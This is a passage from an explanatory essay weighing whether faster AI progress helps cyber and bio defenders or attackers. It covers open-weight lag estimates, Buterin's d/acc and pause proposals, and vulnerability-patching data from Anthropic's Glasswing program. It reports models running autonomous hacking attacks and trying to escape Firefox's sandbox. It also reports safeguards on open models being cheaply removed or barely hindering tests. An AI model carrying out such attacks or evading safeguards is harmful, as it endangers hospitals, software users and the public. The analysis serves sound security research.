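Maxwell Tabarrok argues for optimism about AI on the grounds that defenders have generally kept up with attackers before. Besides the graph of deaths in conflict, he cites computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world or defenders driving them out. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020, which he considers roughly in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. He therefore thinks anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders has to explain why it would differ from these earlier changes.

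His tentative explanation for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a gang of hackers has to secure its own computers, so a technology that favors attack both helps and hurts everyone. This explanation fits states much better than terrorists, because someone who releases a pathogen and doesn't expect to survive has almost nothing to defend.

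Encryption is a difficult case for Tabarrok's argument but supports Nora's. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of exceptional mathematicians to read one another's messages, and often succeeded. Today anyone can download free encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly. This is a very large shift toward defense, and much of the online economy exists because of it. Cybercrime figures may not show such a shift, because people put valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them. The share of online wealth lost to hackers could therefore stay low whether the balance moved toward attackers or defenders.

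The more serious reply is that even if the balance always returns to normal, a rare, extreme swing could do irreparable damage first. Annual deaths in war have ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people, with almost no long-run trend. A comparable swing in deaths from engineered disease would be catastrophic.

A short quiet period is also weak evidence about rare events. Affordable genome sequencing had existed for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. If it had led to a major biological attack once every fifty years on average, there would still have been about an 85% chance of seeing none in that time. Longer records are biased because nobody would be here to compile them if an earlier technology had destroyed civilization. Tabarrok's history is good evidence against the claim that each new technology quickly lets attackers defeat defenders, but it is much weaker evidence about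 attacks that happen once a century.

We also can't predict from history how quickly a particular hospital will install new tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations take decades to absorb a powerful technology because they have to change how they work. They give this as a reason not to fear sudden upheaval, but if they are right, organizations will also be slow to adopt protective AI. An extortion gang doesn't have to follow procurement rules or look after patients, so it may adopt new tools sooner than its targets.

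### Can strong defenses make up for weak ones?

Protection might arrive in time against only some attacks. Wiblin raised with Buterin an argument by Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography. Dai argues that if AI is much better at science than people are, it will speed up many lines of research. If even one of them strongly favors offense, that could be enough to destabilize the world or cause human extinction, however well defenders do in the others.

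Buterin replied on 80,000 Hours that one domain where offense wins need not be fatal, because domains that favor defense can compensate for it. He said cannons made castles obsolete, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors offense more than it did a thousand years ago. That example is shaky because it seems to leave out nuclear weapons. He also said good cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over by hacking.

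Whether this compensation works depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose a terrorist must steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory's computers before making it. If the theft has a 50% chance of success and making the pathogen then has a 10% chance, the overall chance is 5%. Cyber defense that halves the chance of theft lowers the overall chance to 2.5%. But if the design is already public, the terrorist doesn't need to steal it, and the overall chance is 10% however secure the laboratory's computers are.

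A strong defense can make up for a weak one more easily when both protect against the same threat. Clean air can make up for a slow vaccine, for example, because both reduce the spread of the same disease. But even very good cybersecurity would not make up for a failure to defend against biological attacks, so Nora would need adequate protection in each domain where an attack could be catastrophic by itself.

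Nielsen raises the harder possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. He thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is for nobody to know it. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he calls it a good start that leaves the main long-run problem unsolved. In that case, faster general research might discover one before anybody knows to avoid it. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, and so far neither Nora nor Felix has evidence either way.

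### Would a slower route protect as well?

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to defending the fourth premise, although they don't argue for racing ahead. They consider it impractical to keep capable models away from bad actors, and they warn that trying would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. They also don't expect models to screen out misuse by themselves. A model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defense has to come from email filters and web browsers. They recommend resilience, meaning investments that help society absorb many kinds of attack, and they want defenders to have AI tools for tasks such as finding flaws.

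This supports building protection over restricting models, but not building frontier models faster, because filters, better-funded public institutions and secure software all take time and money that a new model doesn't automatically provide. Nielsen also sees funding as the gap in Buterin's plan. Safety is a public good, so the people who supply it capture little of its value. He gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Their makers kept such a small share of the benefit that he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

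Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety, and it concerned timing. They told him that his program would be fine if there were half a century to carry it out, but that developers might build AI with general human ability within three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down bad ones. Buterin accepted that he had offered no real plan for slowing them down, and he proposed two.

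The milder plan is legal liability for harm that AI causes. Buterin prefers to hold users liable, because they decide what a system does, but many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that build and run AI. He also suggests making owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. This would give a hospital group or a laboratory a financial reason to secure its machines, which partly answers Nielsen. But small hospitals that can barely afford updates might go bankrupt, and courts have little power over armies or foreign governments.

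If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorize either all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He thinks a year of work with wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacency, so even a short pause could help defenders a lot.

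Buterin is mainly concerned with runaway superintelligence, and he calls both plans stopgaps to give defensive technology time to develop. Still, they show that a person can want to speed up defenses while slowing frontier AI. If Felix is right that defenders are two years behind, they could catch up during a two-year pause by working at their usual rate. But they might struggle to maintain that rate, because much of the AI they use to search for flaws or design vaccines would run on the same industrial chips, which Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would also switch off.

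## The argument that faster progress helps attackers first

Felix agrees that AI can help protect hospitals, but he expects extortion gangs to get each dangerous new AI skill before most hospitals are ready for it. Whether he is right depends on how, and how quickly, such skills spread.

### How a capability reaches attackers

Suppose a company trains the first model that can break into an ordinary hospital's network without human help. At first only the company's staff can use it, and they may not know what it can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that developers can miss a dangerous capability if they don't test for it rigorously, and that it may be discovered only after the model is widely available.

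Once the company sells access, anyone with an account can try to misuse the model, although the company's safeguards still apply. Someone who steals the parameters can use the model without those safeguards. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, so a small gang would probably have to get the capability some other way.

A rival company can also imitate the model by distilling it or by working out the same methods. Frontier companies now publish less, which makes their methods harder to work out. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now spread mostly through employees changing companies, leaks and independent discovery.

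Even if nobody stole or copied anything, the capability would become cheaper to reproduce. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had come to do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms needed less computation for the same result. Pilz and colleagues combine the two into what they call compute efficiency, a function *f* that gives the performance *p* a developer gets for an investment *i*:

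*p* = *f*(*i*)

As *f* improves, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). At the same time, a fixed budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can build something better than anyone has built before (the performance effect).

The trends they cite give some idea of the speed. The computation that AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate a $100 million training run, which is the upper figure reported for GPT-4, would cost less than $1 million within four years. (Other kinds of model need not improve as fast as image classifiers did.)

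Nora can take some comfort from this account, because the largest companies should stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies could use their better models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But they give two reasons why a lead might not be enough. First, some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. Second, even a large lead may not help in biology, since a very capable model of proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some biological tools also need much less computation than frontier models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a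 thousandth as much as GPT-3.

A small gang's most convenient route to advanced AI is an open-weight release by whichever developer catches up with the frontier. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such a release can't be undone and that the open-weight models' refusals barely hindered its tests.

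These attacks are also cheap to attempt. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got the least far of these models, but at that price a gang can afford many failed attempts.

### How long the head start lasts

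Researchers use the time an open-weight model takes to catch up with a closed one as a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare, because nobody can observe the day a gang first uses a capability.

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient because the open-weight model only has to beat the older closed model in 5% of simulated rescorings. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

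Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to seven or eight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

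AISI looked only at hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others meant for experts, and asked them to carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

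These results have limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI used only a few of them, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than measured. It also warns against applying the results beyond hacking. It can't say whether open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jump it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

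There is no clear trend in these lags. The lag in hacking has shortened, while Epoch's general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The lag is also only an approximation of the head start, which is longer than the lag after a staged release and shorter if attackers can get around the safeguards on the closed version. AISI's range includes the five months that software makers and hospitals needed in the first section's example, so we can't tell from it whether those hospitals would be safe. Large companies with good engineers need much less time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks may have been enough for organizations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which used early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software.

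### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has proposed that policy focus mainly on this interval. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that nobody can keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. A government can monitor the frontier by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, and the cost of building a model at any fixed level of capability falls quickly. She says AI that required a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

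Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by guarding a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It argues that society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

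Toner calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when the capability is widely available, so it can be much longer than a head start. Suppose researchers can tell in January 2027 that models will have a dangerous capability a year later, and open-weight models gain it five months after that. Defenders then have a five-month head start but a seventeen-month buffer, because the buffer includes the year of warning.

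Defenders can't use the new model during the first twelve of those seventeen months, but many of Toner's examples of defensive work don't require it. These include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, and planning how to recover from them. She suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends, with better forecasts at the start and limited delays to wide release at the end. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

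Toner doesn't claim this will always work. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval. A rough calculation shows why Felix would agree. If hospitals need eighteen months to adapt to each new threat and one arrives every year, they are adapting to one or two at any time. If threats arrive twice as often, the same staff must adapt to three at once.

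### Why defenders may gain less from the same model

The argument so far assumes only that defenders are slow. Defenders may also gain less from AI than attackers do, even when both use the same model at the same time, because much of a defender's work is not the kind that AI speeds up.

Suppose an attack takes ten days, nine of them spent on skilled work at a computer. Protecting a hospital group against that attack takes a hundred days, of which twenty are skilled computer work, and the rest goes on testing, approvals and scheduling. A model that does the skilled part ten times as fast cuts the attack from 10 days to 1.9. It cuts the defense from 100 days to 82. The attacker now works about five times as fast as before and the defender about 1.2 times as fast. (The numbers are invented, and an AI that could also run tests and fill in forms would change them a good deal.)

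Defenders have a harder job partly because they have so many targets to protect. Even if a thousand hospitals each have a 99% chance of installing a fix in time, about ten will still be vulnerable when the gang starts looking. Hospitals also have to avoid breaking the equipment they protect, so they need to test an update before installing it on their infusion pumps, while a gang whose program crashes nine machines can try a tenth.

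Above all, defenders usually have to persuade somebody else. A researcher who finds a flaw has to convince the software's maker to fix it, and the maker has to convince its customers to accept an interruption. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) makes the more general point that society often meets new threats with coordinated responses, which move at the speed of institutions rather than technology. It compares this to fire. Anyone can start a fire, but as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, through measures such as building codes, safer materials and alarms. These measures work, but people had to agree to pay for them.

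Defenders also have some advantages. A software maker can read its own source code and doesn't have to hide while searching it. Pilz and colleagues add that a large company can run more copies of a model than a gang can, by a wide margin, and run them faster, which could help even when both sides' models are equally good. These advantages mostly help defenders find problems, but Felix expects the delay to come after problems are found.

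### Knowledge that nobody can defend against

Everything above assumes that a defense exists and that the difficulty is deploying it. A more pessimistic argument is that there may be no adequate defense against some discoveries.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes this argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

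He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that it had taken only some metal, a battery and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Sooner or later ordinary science students would have worked it out, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. It was luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, since nobody knew this in advance.

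Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, police can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world economic output that lasts over a decade.

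Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also doesn't say that a vulnerable world is doomed, since a vulnerability can close again if affordable protection appears. If protection is impossible, the remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance, which in some cases would have to exist before anyone made the dangerous discovery.

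His hypothesis covers all technology, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, connects it to artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically any intellectual task). Nielsen thinks such systems might quickly find recipes for ruin that human scientists would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have found. Nielsen's main claim is that alignment doesn't remove this danger.

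People want AI that understands biology deeply because it could lead to cures, but Nielsen argues that knowing how to make a virus spread less also means knowing how to make it spread more. An aligned model can refuse to share the dangerous part. But armies, open-source groups and people who object to censorship will each have a different view of what is too dangerous to share. Some will build models with few restrictions, and others will remove the restrictions from existing models. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. He concludes that one well-behaved system, or even several, won't protect anyone for long.

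He further argues that much alignment work increases the danger. Training on human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell as products, which helped make ChatGPT a success and start the current AI race. Companies pay for this kind of safety because their customers want it. Safety work outside the model has the funding problem that Nielsen saw in Buterin's plan, so capability grows faster than society's ability to cope with it.

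Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions adapt. If someone in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they might have expected ruin, but people also developed laws and democracy. He has considerable faith in this process without superintelligence and much less with it, because discoveries might come too quickly. A reader commenting on the EA Forum's copy of *ASI existential risk* objects that imperfect defenses only delay disaster, while an aligned superintelligence might provide a lasting solution. Nielsen replies, in effect, that it could do so only if whoever controlled it could stop everyone else from building their own, which would require something close to totalitarian power.

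None of this shows by itself that AI should advance more slowly, since a slower pace only delays the discovery of a recipe for ruin unless people use the time to prepare. Suppose each unit of research progress carries a 1% chance of producing such a recipe, and governments need twenty years to build institutions that could contain one. The chance of finding a recipe before the institutions are ready is about 18% at one unit of progress a year and about 63% at five. But if AI let governments build those institutions in four years, the faster pace would carry no extra risk.

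Some evidence suggests that people can choose not to develop a particular dangerous technology. Biologists had been working toward mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria. Many of the scientists involved later published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They had time to notice the danger because the research was slow and they were doing it themselves.

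### What happens if only the frontier slows down

The main objection to Felix is that the slowdown he wants could take away defenders' head start. Frontier companies are the most likely to slow down, because they are few and governments can find them, but the companies behind them might carry on.

Suppose the followers trail the frontier companies by five months and everyone advances by one unit a month. The frontier companies would reach a capability five units beyond today's frontier after five months, and the followers would reach it after ten. If the frontier companies halve their speed while the followers keep theirs, both reach it after ten months. The slowdown doesn't delay attackers' access, but hospitals lose the five months in which they could have used the capability first.

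Felix can reply that the followers would slow down too, because they learn from frontier models. They train on those models' outputs, copy methods that leak, and learn from the frontier's successes what is worth trying. How much a slowdown at the frontier helps depends on how closely they follow.

| Who slows down | Frontier reaches the capability | Followers reach it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
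| Nobody | Month 5 | Month 10 | 5 months |
| Only the frontier, to half speed | Month 10 | Month 10 | None |
| The frontier to half speed, followers to three-quarters | Month 10 | Month 13.3 | 3.3 months |
| The frontier to half speed, with followers copying each advance five months later | Month 10 | Month 15 | 5 months |
| Both to half speed | Month 10 | Month 20 | 10 months |

If followers slow to three-quarters of their speed, attackers get the capability more than three months later than they would without a slowdown, but defenders' head start is shorter. This is an improvement only for defenders who don't need the frontier model. A city stockpiling masks has 13.3 months instead of 10, but a software maker that uses the model to find flaws has 3.3 months instead of 5. So the objection is strongest for the defenses that depend most on advanced AI, which are also the ones that give Nora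 her best reason for wanting faster progress.

The followers probably depend somewhat on the frontier, but it isn't clear how much. Chips get cheaper for them whatever the frontier companies do, and Pilz and colleagues note that researchers sometimes discover the same methods independently. But followers who caught up completely would have nobody left to copy, so they might slow down after month 10.

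The two models behind the jump of April 2026 offer a partial test of whether followers rely on access to the models they imitate. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5, so other developers could study its answers and train on them, while Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. If open-weight developers take much longer to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills than GPT-5.5's, that would suggest that they do rely on access, and would slow down if the frontier did. If they match both equally quickly, the objection to Felix becomes stronger. Two models can't settle the matter, since one may be harder to match than the other. It would also help to know whether followers' progress slows whenever a frontier company restricts access or delays a release, and how many of the methods in open-weight models their developers worked out themselves.

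## Cybersecurity: finding flaws against fixing them

Nora's argument is strongest for software, where the evidence is also best. In 2026, AI models found flaws in widely used programs faster than people could deal with them, and several organizations published counts of what happened to those flaws.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a program that hospitals use to store scans has a flaw that would let an outsider read them. An extortion gang that finds the flaw has to write and test an attack. It can then try the attack on any hospital that runs the program.

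A well-meaning researcher who finds the same flaw has to wait much longer. The program's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Each hospital then has to test the new version with its own equipment, choose a time when nobody needs the scans, and install it.

AI speeds up the search for flaws, and it can write both attacks and fixes. It can also help maintainers confirm a report by supplying a test that makes the program fail. The remaining steps mostly depend on people. Maintainers have to decide whether they trust a fix, and a hospital has to decide whether it can risk an interruption to install it.

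A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so releasing one starts a race between attackers and users installing it. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Google had found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into an attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry's usual convention is to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it protects them less against an attacker who can work from the fix itself.

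### Tests of attack and defense

In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that software could find and patch flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, teams' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. So even with the models of 2025, automated repair was not far behind automated discovery, at least when patches didn't have to be approved by maintainers or installed by users such as hospitals.

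Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (October 2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Both teams received identical machines with the same flaws and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defense, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent started with only the address of the other team's machine.

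Of the 46 defenders, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw, while 13 of the 46 attackers (28.3%) got in, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0193). But when Balassone and colleagues counted only defenders that also kept their machine's services fully available, the number fell to 11 (23.9%). When they also required that no attacker got in, it fell to 7 (15.2%). Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

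Fourteen of the 25 defenders that patched something also lost some availability, though the patch wasn't always the cause. In a hospital, this might mean that doctors can't open scans that are now safe from outsiders.

The experiment doesn't show that attack and defense are equally easy. With only 46 agents on each side, it could have missed a fairly large difference, and a defender that fixed one flaw may have left others open. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose software ran the agents. The experiment does show that whether attackers or defenders come out ahead depends heavily on what counts as a successful defense.

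AISI, the UK institute that tests frontier models, has measured how well much stronger models can attack. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. The ranges have no active defenders, so the results don't show whether a security team would have noticed and stopped the attack. They do suggest that some networks that relied on attackers running out of skill or patience have lost that protection.

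### Mythos Preview and the Firefox browser

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, through a program called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join.

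Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given one of the most detailed accounts of how a recipient used Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Counting flaws from every source, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

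Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. It doesn't show that the flaw is enough to take over a computer, because an attacker usually has to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of defense, and Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to find out which flaws would be useful. But some of the flaws in the sample Mozilla published were old, including one that had been in the browser for 20 years. A skilled attacker could have found them at any time, which is part of what Nora means by saying that waiting is dangerous.

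To use a model on its code, Mozilla had to build a system in which the model writes and runs tests to prove that a suspected flaw is real. The system also removes duplicates and passes the remaining flaws to engineers. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla advises other teams that they may need to put all other work aside.

Firefox installs updates automatically, so users get its fixes with little effort. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says that the details of a fixed flaw stay private until most users have the update.

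Some of Firefox's protection came from its design rather than from finding flaws. Mozilla's logs showed that the models tried many times to escape from the sandbox, the restricted part of the browser that handles web pages, by a route that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed the design to close that whole route, instead of fixing each flaw along it.

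### Open-source software

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that companies and hospitals rely on, and few projects have a staff like Mozilla's. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 such projects and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) posted some of the May figures to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

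| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. The pile of reported but unpatched flaws therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At that rate maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. (Some of the reports are false alarms, which shortens the job.)

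Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in one month, while the maintainers of 680 open-source projects have fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

Most of the candidates haven't reached maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Some maintainers, already dealing with many poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic in May to send its findings more slowly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a policy of trying to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

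Writing a fix seems to take less time than waiting for someone to get to it. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, although maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest ones. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, which they could do without persuading outside maintainers to act.

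Anthropic has tried to work around the shortage of reviewers by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that this can shift the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had checked, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six had low severity.

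That is a much worse record than the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic counts as real, but Anthropic's figure covers only findings that a security firm has checked. It also includes real bugs that maintainers had already heard about or will never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Curl is only one project, but Stenberg's experience suggests that maintainers who get raw model output may spend most of their time rejecting it.

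### How many flaws has anyone fixed?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical of the project. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. It calls this a "staggering failure."

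Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher number than the ledger. In September, VulnCheck noticed that the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. By November the figures were 629 and 217. If the ledger is right, fixing has nearly stopped, but if the dashboard is right, the number of fixes rose by about half in two months. The dashboard seems the better guide to how many patches exist because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic or publishing a notice. But outsiders can't check most of those patches individually. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws the models found.

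VulnCheck also reads the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so in most cases its models probably just found the same flaw twice.

Better evidence that different searchers find the same flaws comes from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Its developers said in November that they had seen several cases where an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), they will now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Such overlap favors defenders, as long as they search first and fix what they find. An attacker with a similar model is especially likely to find a flaw that waits six months for a fix.

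None of these figures measures how many fixes users have installed. Anthropic notes that a flaw can count as patched even if few people have installed the patch. The closest substitute is a finding by the ratings agency Moody's. According to an October summary in Infosecurity Magazine, it showed that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

### Record patching without a wave of attacks

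If the new models were helping attackers as much as defenders, we might expect attacks to increase. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

Later figures are similar. Microsoft fixed an average of around 100 flaws a month in 2025. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, and it credits AI for the increase. In each of October and November, it knew of only one flaw that attackers had used before the fix came out. As of mid-November, about 95,000 flaws had entered the public catalog in 2026, and only around 200 of them were on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 flaws to Anthropic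 and found that attackers had used only 2 of them.

This is good news for Nora, but there are several reasons for caution. The share of flaws that attackers use falls automatically when AI adds thousands of obscure ones to the catalog. The number of flaws in use is also a poor measure of the number of victims. Help Net Security reports that a single attack through the company Optimizely hit 178 organizations. Some attacks also become known late. In the same week, Google revealed that a suspected espionage group had been using a flaw in VMware's software since at least early September, more than two months before a fix existed.

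Attackers may also need new flaws less than the patching figures suggest. Over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A hospital could install every patch the day it is released and still lose its records because of a leaked password.

Most importantly, attackers may not have had models like Mythos Preview for most of this period. If open-weight models again trail by four to seven months, the first comparable one would have appeared between August and November 2026, though AISI wasn't sure they would keep up after such a large jump. Either way, a quiet summer is compatible with Felix's view, since he expects the trouble to start when the head start ends.

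### Disagreement about the long run

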